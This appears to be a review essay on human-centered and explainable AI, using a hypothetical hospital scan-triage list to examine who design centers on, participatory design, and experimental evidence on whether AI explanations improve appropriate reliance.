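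Saving one patient 95 minutes seems worth delaying each of the others by 6. But the delay grows if the developer makes the software more sensitive, because it then flags more people without a blockage, who also go ahead of the patients with bleeding. In Mastrianni and colleagues' model, the delay for patients with bleeding grew to about 50 minutes as false alarms increased. Adding software that detects bleeding helps those patients, but it delays people with urgent conditions that neither product is designed to detect.

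Studies in real hospitals have mostly measured the gains. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) examined software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. During working hours, the average time from scan to report for patients with clots fell from 69 to 47 minutes. On nights, weekends and holidays, when scans arrived less often, the time did not change significantly. The comparison covered only patients who had clots, so it cannot show whether other patients waited longer.

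A hospital can also report much faster turnaround without measuring how long any patient waited. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists in Singapore read 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival. After a four-week break, they read the same X-rays again with software that ranked them and helped write the reports. The median time per report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and average turnaround fell by 91 percent. Some of the gain may have come from seeing the X-rays a second time. Sridharan and colleagues measured turnaround from the start of the radiologist's session and warn that this is not equivalent to an individual patient's waiting time. A manager might still quote the 91 percent as proof that the department had met its target.

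### Different advice for the same hospital

Suppose the radiologists want to finish one scan before they start another. The manager wants 90 percent of reports done within an hour, which is easiest if the radiologists clear the quick, normal cases first. A patient needs attention soon for bleeding that the software does not check for.

An HCXAI team would probably begin with what the radiologist needs to know. It might add a note that the software has not checked a scan for bleeding. This helps the patient if the radiologist has time to act on the note, but the order of the list and the manager's target stay the same. The team could also write explanations for patients, who have some legal grounds in Europe to ask for them. These explanations would not shorten the four-hour wait, and Ankolekar (2026) argues in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* that technical, clinical and literacy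 barriers can make even well-meant explanations unusable.

An HCML team might let radiologists reorder cases and retrain the model on their corrections. If the radiologists tend to move easy cases up near the end of a shift, the model will learn to treat convenient cases as urgent. A team that also thought about the people in the data would check how "urgent" was defined in the old records. If the definition came from the department's deadlines, the model has learned the manager's target, and the team should replace that target with a medical outcome.

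A trustworthy AI team would start from the patient's claim to safe and equal treatment. It might set a maximum wait for unflagged patients and compare waits between groups. The radiologist would then have to put up with some interruptions, and the manager might miss the target.

| Person at the center | Likely change to the list | Who may lose out |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, as recipient of explanations | Show the reasons for the order and what the software did not check | Patients, if nobody has time to act on the notes |
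| Radiologist, as teacher | Retrain the model on radiologists' corrections | Patients whose scans are slow to read |
| Patient, as the person modeled | Define "urgent" by medical outcome | The manager, whose deadlines no longer count |
| Patient, as holder of rights | Limit every patient's wait and compare groups | The radiologist and the manager |

A team can design for someone other than the person its agenda usually starts from. But if it never discusses the choice, it will probably design for the radiologist, who is on site and can point out problems with the interface.

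### People who never use the system

Computer scientists have traditionally equated the human with the user. Chancellor uses face recognition at an airport to show who this leaves out. The user could be the traveler whose face the system checks, or the customs agent who reads the result. Either choice excludes people in the background whose faces the camera may also recognize, people whose photographs helped train the system, with or without their consent, and anyone who refuses to have their face scanned.

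Better design for users would do little for these people. A clear explanation of a match helps the agent, but the person in the background may not know that the system has recognized them. Someone who refuses the scan leaves no usage record, so designers who study those records will not learn why that person refused. Chancellor's advice to ask people what they need therefore extends to everyone with a stake in a system. Another option is the "post-user" approach of Eric Baumer and Jed Brubaker, who study relationships with technology that the word "use" does not cover.

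The hospital has similar groups. Former patients supplied the scans that trained the model, and some current patients might prefer that a person decide the order. Refusing is harder for them than for people at the airport, because even if the software skips a patient's scan, it still ranks everyone else's, which determines how long that patient waits.

### Disabled people as subjects and as users

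Designers also overlook some of the people who do use AI. *The Medicalization Gap in Accessible Explainable AI* (2026), presented at the CHI workshop on human-centered explainable AI, reviews research on explainable AI and disability. Researchers used explainable AI to diagnose or study disabled people in 76 of the 77 papers, and designed explanations for them in only one. A separate search for work on language models and agents found ten papers, none of which involved designing accessible explanations for users.

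Diagnosis is a worthwhile use of explainable AI, and the high percentage may partly reflect how much medical research there is. The search found only one paper of the other kind, which is more telling. A doctor can use a highlighted scan to check why a model has diagnosed an eye disease, but the patient, who may be going blind, gets no explanation they can use.

Blind people rely on AI in phone apps that describe whatever is in front of the camera. A common way to explain such a description is to lay a heat map over the photograph, but a blind user cannot see it. *The Perceptual Gap* (Choudhury, 2026) searched nearly 3,000 accessibility papers from four publication venues and found only five on explainable AI, plus five more from elsewhere.

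A spoken explanation would at least reach the user, but it could be wrong. Choudhury therefore suggests that designers identify which parts of a description a person can check. If the app reports a red mug on the table, a blind person can feel the mug but cannot confirm the color. Choudhury also wants disabled people to take part at every step of training. They helped to collect the data for VizWiz, a well-known image dataset, but people without disabilities wrote the labels and captions. The captions may therefore leave out what a blind person would want to know, and better explanations would not supply the missing information.

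According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), explanations often fail children and people with little education or digital experience, and the faithfulness of explanations can vary with race and gender. A hospital that checked only the average faithfulness of its AI's explanations would miss such differences between patients.

### What developers and users care about

Developers and users may also disagree about what makes a system human-centered. In *Where is the human in human-centered AI?*, Bingley, Curtis and colleagues (2023) asked 75 AI developers and 130 users open questions and sorted the answers by theme. Developers cared about ethics, privacy and security, much as the guidelines advise. These were not major themes among users, whose good experiences depended largely on the AI's social impact. Both groups cared about how well the AI worked. Users also cared more about being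 understood by AI than about understanding it.

The last result is awkward for HCXAI, because a user who complains that a system has misunderstood them may want a way to correct it more than an explanation of its reasoning. Interactive machine learning seems closer to what these users wanted. Bingley and colleagues conclude that developers focus on avoiding harm and should pay more attention to what people need in their lives.

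The study does not show that users consider privacy unimportant. People describing their experience of a product tend to mention what they noticed, and they may notice privacy only after losing it. The survey also covered only developers and users. A patient whose scan the software ranked would belong to neither group and might care most about a safeguard that no user mentioned.

### Is "human-centered" too individual?

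Some critics think adding more kinds of users would not solve the problem. Wang, Cooper and Eby (2024), in *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence*, object that developers study people one at a time and assume that what is good for each user is good for society. Before and after releasing ChatGPT, for example, OpenAI collected ratings of its answers and asked experts to provoke harmful ones. These methods can improve the answers, but they reveal little about what happens to a school or a court when millions of people start using the product.

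ChatGPT's false answers about Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, could damage his reputation even if he never used it. Voters told Hood that ChatGPT was describing him as a criminal who had gone to prison for bribery, when he was actually the whistleblower who had exposed the scandal. Hood had lawyers to challenge OpenAI, but a job applicant might never learn that an employer had read something similar about them.

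Wang and colleagues use an example from education to show how harm can spread through an institution. In early 2023, OpenAI released a tool for detecting AI-written text that caught 26 percent of such text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human writing. At those rates, if AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, the tool would flag 26 of them and 81 of the 900 written by students. Many of those wrongly flagged students might never have used ChatGPT, so a survey of ChatGPT users would miss them. Wang and colleagues want researchers to study groups and institutions as well as individuals, and to follow the effects over years.

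*Making sense of the ‘Human’ in human‑centered AI* (2025) makes a more philosophical criticism. It analyzes prominent texts on human-centered AI and identifies five features of the "human" in them: universalism, individualism, instrumentalism, psychologism and exceptionalism. Roughly, these texts treat people as all alike, as separate individuals, in terms of tools and purposes, as minds to be studied, and as set apart from everything else. The paper contrasts this picture with the work of the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, for whom human life is essentially political. On that view, people with different interests have to argue about which patients should wait longest and decide together, because measuring what each patient needs cannot settle the question.

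Michel Foucault raised doubts about the word "human" itself in *The Order of Things* (1966), where he argued that the modern idea of "man", a being who both studies and is studied, is only about two centuries old and may disappear again. Defining the human implies that some people fall short of the definition, and slave owners and the perpetrators of genocide have used such definitions. If designers take a person enhanced by AI as their ideal, they may come to place less value on people who cannot or will not use it. Foucault's argument also suggests that people do not always benefit from being at the center, as when those 76 papers centered disabled people as objects of study.

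Defenders of human-centered AI can reply that these critics attack a narrow version of it. Since the 1990s, practitioners of value-sensitive design have considered "indirect stakeholders", people affected by a technology they don't use. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, argues that AI must be centered on users, communities and society. Chancellor's definition also goes beyond users. Wang and colleagues acknowledge much of this, but answer that because developers get little guidance on how to consider society, developers return to problems they know how to measure, such as toxic answers.

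The reply rebuts the charge that nobody has thought about society, but it does not fully answer the Arendtian objection, because a developer could study users, communities and society in detail and still make every decision alone. Whether human-centered AI can meet that objection depends on whether people other than developers get to decide anything.

### Who takes part, when and with what power

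Participatory design is the main tradition that tries to give them that power. *What is (H)CI* (Agarwal, Forghani and colleagues, 2026) describes how HCI researchers first saw people as users processing information on a screen, then as people with values and concerns, and in participatory design as stakeholders and co-designers. Participatory design began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when researchers and trade unions worked to give employees a say in how computers changed their jobs.

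In *Participatory AI*, Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) apply this tradition to AI. They want the people who use AI or live with its consequences to have a say at every stage, from conception and training to later changes. They focus on systems that developers adapt from existing large models, because training such a model from scratch can cost more than a billion dollars and no community could realistically take part. Their five cases show how much influence people had in practice.

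| Case | Who took part | What they influenced | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish high schools | Teachers and students | Lessons, tools and the labels that trained the models | The teacher community has not grown beyond the pilot school |
| Design and music | 30 professionals in interviews and workshops, and pairs of designers who tried a prototype | When designers used AI suggestions | Developers of the large models did not consult them |
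| Wikipedia | Volunteer editors | What counts as a good suggestion, and every final edit | Only five editors tested the tool |
| Farm weather forecasts | Farmers, one of them on the company's advisory board | The design of the maps and the location of weather stations | The company owns the stations and the data |
| LEGO quality control | Workers who measure parts | The problem to solve and the interface | Researchers alone chose the AI methods |

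Nearly all the participants were users or likely users of the tools. Farmers who could not afford the forecasts and readers of Wikipedia had no comparable role. Elmqvist and colleagues' principle includes people who live with the consequences of AI, but their cases offer little evidence of how to involve these people. None of the cases comes from healthcare, where the difference between the user and the affected person is often largest.

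People also have less influence when they join a project late. Elmqvist and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fernando Delgado and colleagues, who found that most participation in AI projects comes after developers have made the core decisions. The LEGO workers joined much earlier. The idea of using AI to guide their measurements came from visits and workshops at the start of the project, and the workers later rejected augmented-reality glasses in favor of a display built into the table. But they had no part in choosing the model. The Danish students had more influence over what a model learned, because they labeled sentences from Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales and the researchers trained models on those labels.

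People can be involved from the start and still have no power to decide. Eric Corbett and colleagues compared recent projects with Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation", which runs from manipulating people at the bottom, through informing and consulting them, to giving them control at the top. They found that most projects informed or consulted people but did not share control. By that measure, Wikipedia's editors did well on individual edits, because the software can only highlight sentences, not change an article. The farmers had a seat on the advisory board but did not own the data from their fields.

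Participants can also ask for things that make a system harder to judge. The weather company's maps showed probabilities, which made them more accurate than the sharp radar images farmers were used to. The company learned that farmers might think the unfamiliar look meant worse forecasts, so it redesigned the maps to look more like what they expected. Elmqvist and colleagues consider the new maps faithful to the model. But a company that followed its customers' preferences further could hide uncertainty they need to know about.

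Elmqvist and colleagues argue that early participation avoids costly mistakes and leads to better results. The rejected glasses are a plausible example. However, they chose the cases from their own research and contacts, and none includes a comparison with a similar project run without participation. The cases are better evidence of what participation can look like than of how much it improves a system.

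Elmqvist and colleagues admit that a participatory method from a rich region with strong unions may not work everywhere. Even LEGO had trouble freeing workers for the sessions. But participation can work on a larger scale. In one project, contributors without formal training helped build machine translation for more than 30 African languages. To make participants' influence last, Elmqvist and colleagues suggest that unions bargain over the design of AI systems, since European law gives affected people ways to complain but hardly any role in design.

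If the hospital invites three former patients to comment on the radiologists' screen a month before launch, the developer will already have defined "urgent", and the patients can only suggest changes to the display. They would have more power if they joined before the purchase and could vote on which conditions the software should look for and how long an unflagged patient may wait. They might still disagree, because the reordering that helps a patient with a blocked artery delays a patient with bleeding. The hospital would also have to decide who speaks for patients too ill to attend.

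## Do explanations lead to justified trust?

However the hospital settles who decides, a radiologist still has to judge every night how far to follow the list. Many researchers hope that a good explanation will improve that judgment, and this hope joins HCXAI to trustworthy AI. The argument has four premises:

1. The explanation is faithful enough to what drove the output.
2. The person attends to the explanation and understands it.
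3. The explanation helps the person tell right outputs from wrong ones.
4. The person then relies more on the right outputs and less on the wrong ones.

Suppose the software puts a scan at the top of the radiologist's list and correctly highlights the bright spot that raised its score. The radiologist recognizes the spot as a harmless calcium deposit, not fresh blood, and moves the case down. If the radiologist regularly catches errors this way, their trust in the software is warranted, because that trust would fall if the software got worse.

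### Measuring appropriate reliance

People's answers about trust are a poor guide to what they do, although asking them is the easiest way to study it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied on the AI more tended to follow its advice more, but the correlation was only 0.425, so their answers accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in how often they followed it.

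Researchers can also record behavior. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two measures. The agreement fraction is the share of a person's final decisions that match the AI's advice. It counts cases where the person would have given the same answer without the advice, so researchers often ask for an answer before showing the advice and again afterward. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements where the person switches to the AI's answer.

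Both measures treat following bad advice the same as following good advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore measure appropriate reliance with two ratios, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases where the person switched to the right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right}}$$

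$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases where the person kept the right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong}}$$

Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and the values are reversed for someone who always ignores it. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the two ratios are such that the person and the AI are more accurate together than either would be alone.

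Suppose a radiologist marks 100 old scans as urgent or not urgent, sees the software's answer for each, and then answers again. The radiologist's first answers and the software's answers are each right for 70 scans, but not the same 70. The hospital runs this test without explanations, then repeats it with a similar radiologist who also sees explanations of the software's answers. All the numbers are invented.

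| First answer and software's verdict | Scans | Right in the end, without explanations | Right in the end, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Radiologist wrong, software right | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| Radiologist right, software wrong | 20 | 15 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **75** | **70** |

With explanations, RAIR rises from 10/20 = 0.50 to 14/20 = 0.70, and RSR falls from 15/20 = 0.75 to 6/20 = 0.30.

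| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| Agreement fraction | 75% | 88% |
| Switch fraction | 37.5% | 70% |
| RAIR | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| RSR | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wrong verdicts followed (overreliance) | 50% | 80% |
| Final accuracy | 75% | 70% |

With explanations, the radiologist follows more bad advice and gets five more scans wrong. The radiologist and the software together do no better than either did alone. A manager who saw only the trust ratings would still consider the explanations a success.

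The number of right answers depends on both ratios:

$$\text{right answers} = N_{\text{both right}} + N_{\text{only AI right}} \times \text{RAIR} + N_{\text{only person right}} \times \text{RSR}$$

In the example, the AI alone is right as often as the radiologist alone, so explanations help only if they raise RAIR by more than they lower RSR. If the AI were far more accurate than the person, RAIR would matter much more. Anything that made people agree with the AI would then raise their accuracy, even if it didn't improve their judgment.

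Real experiments have found milder versions of this pattern. *Explain To Decide* reports that in a study of 200 participants by Schemmer and colleagues, explanations affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a clearer trade-off. Explanations that included examples led to a higher RAIR than explanations that only listed features, but to a lower RSR than no explanation. The estimates were imprecise, with the drop in RSR somewhere between 1 and 25 percent.

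### When faithfulness matters

A chatbot that answers a factual question usually adds supporting details, which may be sound even if they don't reflect how it reached its answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 16 people to think aloud while they answered questions with ChatGPT's help. Nine thought its responses showed, at least to some extent, how it had reached its answers, especially when it listed steps or cited sources. Four others, who all knew language models well, disagreed.

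In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) found that people's impressions of an explanation are a poor guide to where it came from. They showed 125 high school graduates an AI's answers to problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Some also saw the reasoning trace, the text the model generated on its way to the answer. Others saw a defense of the answer that a different model wrote afterward. Participants said the defense helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83 percent of cases, compared with 57 percent for the trace. The trace may not have accurately reflected the AI's reasoning either, but the model that wrote the defense had played no part in producing the answer.

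An unfaithful explanation can still help someone judge an answer. One AI answer in Kim and colleagues' materials included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Anyone who compares the two figures can see that the answer is wrong, whether or not the model used them to produce it.

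The first premise is therefore stronger than necessary for answers that people can check directly. It matters more when they cannot check the answer and have to judge the process that produced it. A radiologist can look for blood in the scan at the top of the list, but needs some assurance that the bottom scan's low score reflects the patient's condition and not the type of scanner before leaving it unopened for four hours.

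### The cost of checking

After the think-aloud sessions, Kim and colleagues ran an experiment with 308 people. Each answered eight difficult two-choice questions with help from an AI system called Theta, which included links to sources in four of its answers. 189 participants never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they could. Participants opened links for 26 percent of the answers that had them, compared with 64 percent in the think-aloud sessions, where a researcher was observing. Studies in which people know they are being watched may therefore overestimate how carefully people check.

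Not checking can be a sensible way to save time. Participants who opened a link spent 2.1 minutes on the question, compared with 1.1 minutes for those who didn't. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain. They asked people to solve mazes with advice from a simulated AI. In a small maze, checking an explanation takes about as much effort as finding the exit, so the explanation saves nothing. In a large one, checking whether a marked path runs into a wall is much quicker than searching for the exit. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking easier than doing the task.

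This is partly why some explanations work better than others. A colored region on a scan shows the radiologist where to look, which makes it faster to check for blood in that spot, but the radiologist still has to read the whole scan to check whether the software missed blood elsewhere.

Many explanations do not make an AI's answers easier to check. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review studies of people who received false information from an AI. They distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few directly measured doubt or checking. They suggest that links make checking easier, whereas an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. General warnings had weak and mixed effects. In one study, medical students who saw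 the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" were about as likely to take its diagnostic advice as those who did not.

In everyday use, chatbots often seem to appeal to evidence without making it easy to inspect. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analyzed 489,283 exchanges from collections of real chatbot conversations. In about three-quarters of them, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Of these answers, 31.9 percent appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33 percent contained a web address. Users asked the chatbot to support its answer or disputed it 28.7 percent of the time. The records do not show whether users opened links or searched elsewhere, and they may be missing some of the sources that users originally saw.

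Designers can also require users to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, a technique called cognitive forcing. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which this reduced overreliance. The technique would suit a radiologist reading a single difficult scan. It would make less sense for the list as a whole, because the software is meant to rank scans that nobody has read yet.

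### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Early experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in nearly all of these experiments, the AI alone was more accurate than the people using its advice and explanations. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 percent of the time alone and 75 percent with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87 percent of the time, so they would have done better to copy its answers. Explanations could have raised accuracy in such experiments just by making people copy the AI more often.

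Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. In their studies of 1,626 people, some participants decided whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive, and others answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right 84 percent of the time on the reviews and 65 percent on the logic questions. Everyone who worked with it saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. After every review, participants learned whether they had been right. Those who judged reviews earned a larger bonus if they scored above 90 percent, which they could not do by copying the AI.

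People working with the AI did better on all three tasks than people or the AI did alone, but explanations added no significant benefit. On the beer reviews, participants were right 89 percent of the time when they saw only the AI's confidence, and 88 percent when they also saw the words that had most influenced its recommendation. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. Explanations written by a human expert helped no more than the automatic ones, so the lack of benefit cannot be due only to poor explanations.

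The book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, participants who saw an explanation of its choice did about 5 percent better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could spot these mistakes without help. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants may have learned to rely on the AI less after seeing such obvious errors.

Kim and colleagues asked the same question about language models. Theta, the system in their study, correctly answered half of each participant's eight questions. Some answers came alone, and others came with an explanation, links to sources or both. The table shows how often participants ended up with the right answer.

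| What Theta provided | Theta was right | Theta was wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and more confident in themselves. When Theta was wrong, adding an explanation raised participants' confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.47 out of 7 and reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65 to 28 percent. The invented radiologist likewise trusts the software more and makes more mistakes when it is wrong.

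Sources helped in both situations. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link got the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had links but did not open them. Careful people may be more likely to open links, so this comparison does not show how much the links helped. Comparing answers with and without links gives better evidence, because Kim and colleagues assigned links at random. However, they used real, relevant and mostly accurate sources. Links to irrelevant or invented pages might only make a wrong answer look more credible.

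The best design also depends on how often the AI is right. If people behaved as they did in the experiment regardless of Theta's accuracy, providing both explanations and sources would produce more right answers overall than sources alone once Theta was right more than about 57 percent of the time. A company with a more accurate system could reasonably include explanations to improve the average result, even though its users would catch fewer of the remaining errors, but for a hospital those errors may matter more than the average.

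Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, as the one about Brazil did. Participants accepted the wrong answer 70 percent of the time when its explanation was contradictory and 83 percent of the time when it was consistent. Some of this difference may be due to the questions, since only three explanations were contradictory. Even so, people did use a flaw they could see for themselves, which supports the third premise.

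Palod and colleagues tried to reveal possible flaws by having a model argue both for and against each answer. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy of judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
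| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Participants who read arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. This is encouraging, but with 25 people in each group, the gap between 54.2 and 46.9 percent is about seven answers. Palod and colleagues also claim that traces and one-sided arguments increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But by their own figures, false trust was highest when participants saw no explanation, at 47.3 percent, compared with 43.9 percent for one-sided arguments. Only one-sided arguments made participants accept more wrong answers, by four percentage points, so the study is better evidence for two-sided arguments than against the other kinds of explanation.

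It also shows why developers should not rely on users' opinions of an explanation. Participants accepted 87 percent of the answers when they found the reasoning trace helpful and 36 percent when they found it unhelpful, but their judgments were correct less often when they found it helpful (56 percent, compared with 67 percent).

Explanations can help more when people know enough to test them. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players teamed up with AI agents. For some questions, the human players first agreed on an answer, then made a final choice after seeing suggestions from two agents, each with an explanation and a confidence score. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. An agent reasoned correctly but made an arithmetic mistake and suggested carbon, with 93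 percent confidence. A player who knew that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 could work out that the answer was element 7, nitrogen.

Teams were 12 percent more likely to abandon a wrong answer when an agent's explanation cited specific clues from the question. Confidence scores were much less useful. When the team and an agent disagreed, choosing the more confident side did little better than chance. The explanations came from 16 agents, so the agents that cited clues may also have been better in other ways.

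Teams were at particular risk of error when an agent agreed with them. When one agent supported a team's wrong answer, the team did not adopt a correct suggestion 64.5 percent of the time. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites similar research in which people examined an AI's reasoning less closely if they agreed with its conclusion. A radiologist who suspects that a scan is normal may therefore give little thought to the software's reasons for ranking it low.

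Reducing overreliance is not enough if people also start to ignore good advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To rely or not to rely?*, tested several interventions on logic questions and numerical estimates. They added disclaimers, highlighted parts of the AI's advice, or had the AI imply its answer without stating it. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, the interventions reduced overreliance but did not improve appropriate reliance. People who see a disclaimer, for example, still have to work out which advice is wrong.

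### Acting on what people notice

The last premise can fail even if the others hold, because someone may notice that a system is often wrong and still follow it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined this in four experiments. In the first, 123 students answered 30 difficult questions on science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to say false things. On the first four questions, it was either always right, right half the time or always wrong. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's original answer.

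After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer, and many of them adjusted how much they relied on the assistant. On the last question, 95 percent adopted the assistant's answer if it had been right every time before, compared with 61 percent if it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, a new group of students received no such feedback, and they adopted the assistant's answer about equally often whether it had always been right (90 percent) or always wrong (89 percent). They did this even though they rated the always-right assistant as making fewer mistakes.

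The students had been unsure of their original answers to the last question in both experiments, so they had little reason to resist. The third experiment was a harder test because the researchers chose a last question that each of the 420 participants had answered correctly, with 95 percent confidence on average. The assistant then argued for the wrong answer. Some participants had a conversation with it, while others saw only a one-line hint that named an answer. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer.

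| | Assistant right on the first four questions | Assistant wrong on the first four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong every time persuaded 48 percent of participants to abandon an answer they had been almost certain of. The previously reliable assistant persuaded 38 percent, which was not significantly different. Overall, conversations persuaded 42 percent and hints 17 percent, even though the advice was always wrong, so giving reasons made bad advice more convincing.

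Conversation may also help people recognize correct answers. In the first two experiments, participants who disagreed with the assistant on the first question, before it had a track record, switched to its answer 84 percent of the time when it was right and 57 percent when it was wrong. They had been confident about these questions, so they probably knew enough to notice some bad arguments. The evidence is mixed, however, because this difference did not appear on the first question of the third experiment.

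In the fourth experiment, where everyone received feedback, participants responded to an AI's track record more than to a person's. They adopted the AI's last answer 90 percent of the time if the AI had always been right and 55 percent if it had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51 and 45 percent.

These experiments are an extreme case, since ordinary assistants are not always wrong and their developers do not instruct them to mislead users. But the experiments suggest that showing people how often a system is right may improve their reliance on it more than explaining its answers. Radiologists often get such feedback late or not at all, so a weekly report on the cases the software ranked badly might help them more than a clearer explanation of each ranking.

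Ventura and colleagues tested another approach, warning people about a model's limits before they used it. They asked 418 people in the United Kingdom to assess 15 AI predictions about possible skin cancers. For each one, participants saw the image, a cancer score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. Beforehand, different groups saw no examples, examples of confident or unconfident predictions, or one of each. A final group also learned that slightly rotating or blurring an image could greatly change the prediction.

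Only the warning about rotation and blurring reliably affected how well people's ratings of individual cases matched the AI's performance. This effect appeared in only some analyses, and only in comparison with the group that saw no examples. It did not appear in a general questionnaire about trust in the system. Participants' ratings also did not become more accurate over the 15 cases. This is unsurprising given Jones and colleagues' findings, because nobody told participants which predictions were correct.

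Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they learned beforehand. The set of cases explained about 31 percent of the variation in how closely people's ratings matched the AI's performance, while the introductory information explained about 3 percent. But the 31 percent does not show that people noticed the AI's mistakes, because the AI was more accurate on some sets than on others. Even if everyone had rated every prediction at 70 percent, the ratings would have matched the AI's performance more closely for some sets.

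More specific warnings may work better. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which people read descriptions of where an AI tended to fail. The descriptions improved their detection of errors and their reliance on the AI in three kinds of task. The seamful version of the radiologists' list, with its mark on children's scans, would give this kind of warning.

### Decisions without a right answer

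All these studies judged people's reliance by whether the AI was right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that many important decisions have no such standard. They describe a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI correctly identifies the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips and suffers a head injury. The hiker's trust was well calibrated, because the AI's answer was correct. But the hiker might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience.

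Benk and Sokol borrow a distinction from decision theory. In a *small-world* problem, the options and possible outcomes are known, even if their probabilities are not. In a *large-world* problem, people may not know what all the options are, what could happen or even what they want. They argue that calibrating trust makes sense only in a small world, for three reasons:

- Someone must be able to say whether the AI's output was correct.
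- The standard must stay the same, but an AI may change what its users want.
- The options and goals must be settled in advance, although settling them is often the hardest part of the decision.

In a large world, trusting the AI is only one possible strategy. People can also follow a rule, take a small, reversible step, or delegate the decision to someone else. An experiment that only measures whether they accepted the AI's recommendation cannot show whether they chose a good strategy.

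Neither ratio can be calculated without knowing who was right. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* studies personal and moral advice, where there may be no single correct answer. The radiologists' list contains both kinds of problem. Doctors can usually establish later whether a scan shows bleeding, but which patients should wait longest is a value judgment, and agreeing with the software about it doesn't make a radiologist right.

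One reply is that researchers should define decisions more carefully. Guo and colleagues (2024) compare people's choices with those of an ideal decision maker who has the same information, knows the value of every outcome and updates probabilities correctly. Researchers can then separate a failure to rely on the AI at the right times from a failure to tell good advice from bad. Hullman and colleagues (2025) argue that many experiments leave the decision problem underspecified, so their results can describe what people did without showing that they chose badly. Benk and Sokol agree that these experiments are underspecified, but answer that such a framework works only when the decision problem is already settled, which excludes the decisions that interest them most.

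This disagreement does not undermine the experimental results. Whether Brazil has two-thirds of South America's people is clearly a small-world question, and explanations still led people to accept more wrong answers. Benk and Sokol do not reject calibration for such questions, but they add that even an explanation that worked perfectly for them might be of little use to someone who has not yet decided what to ask.

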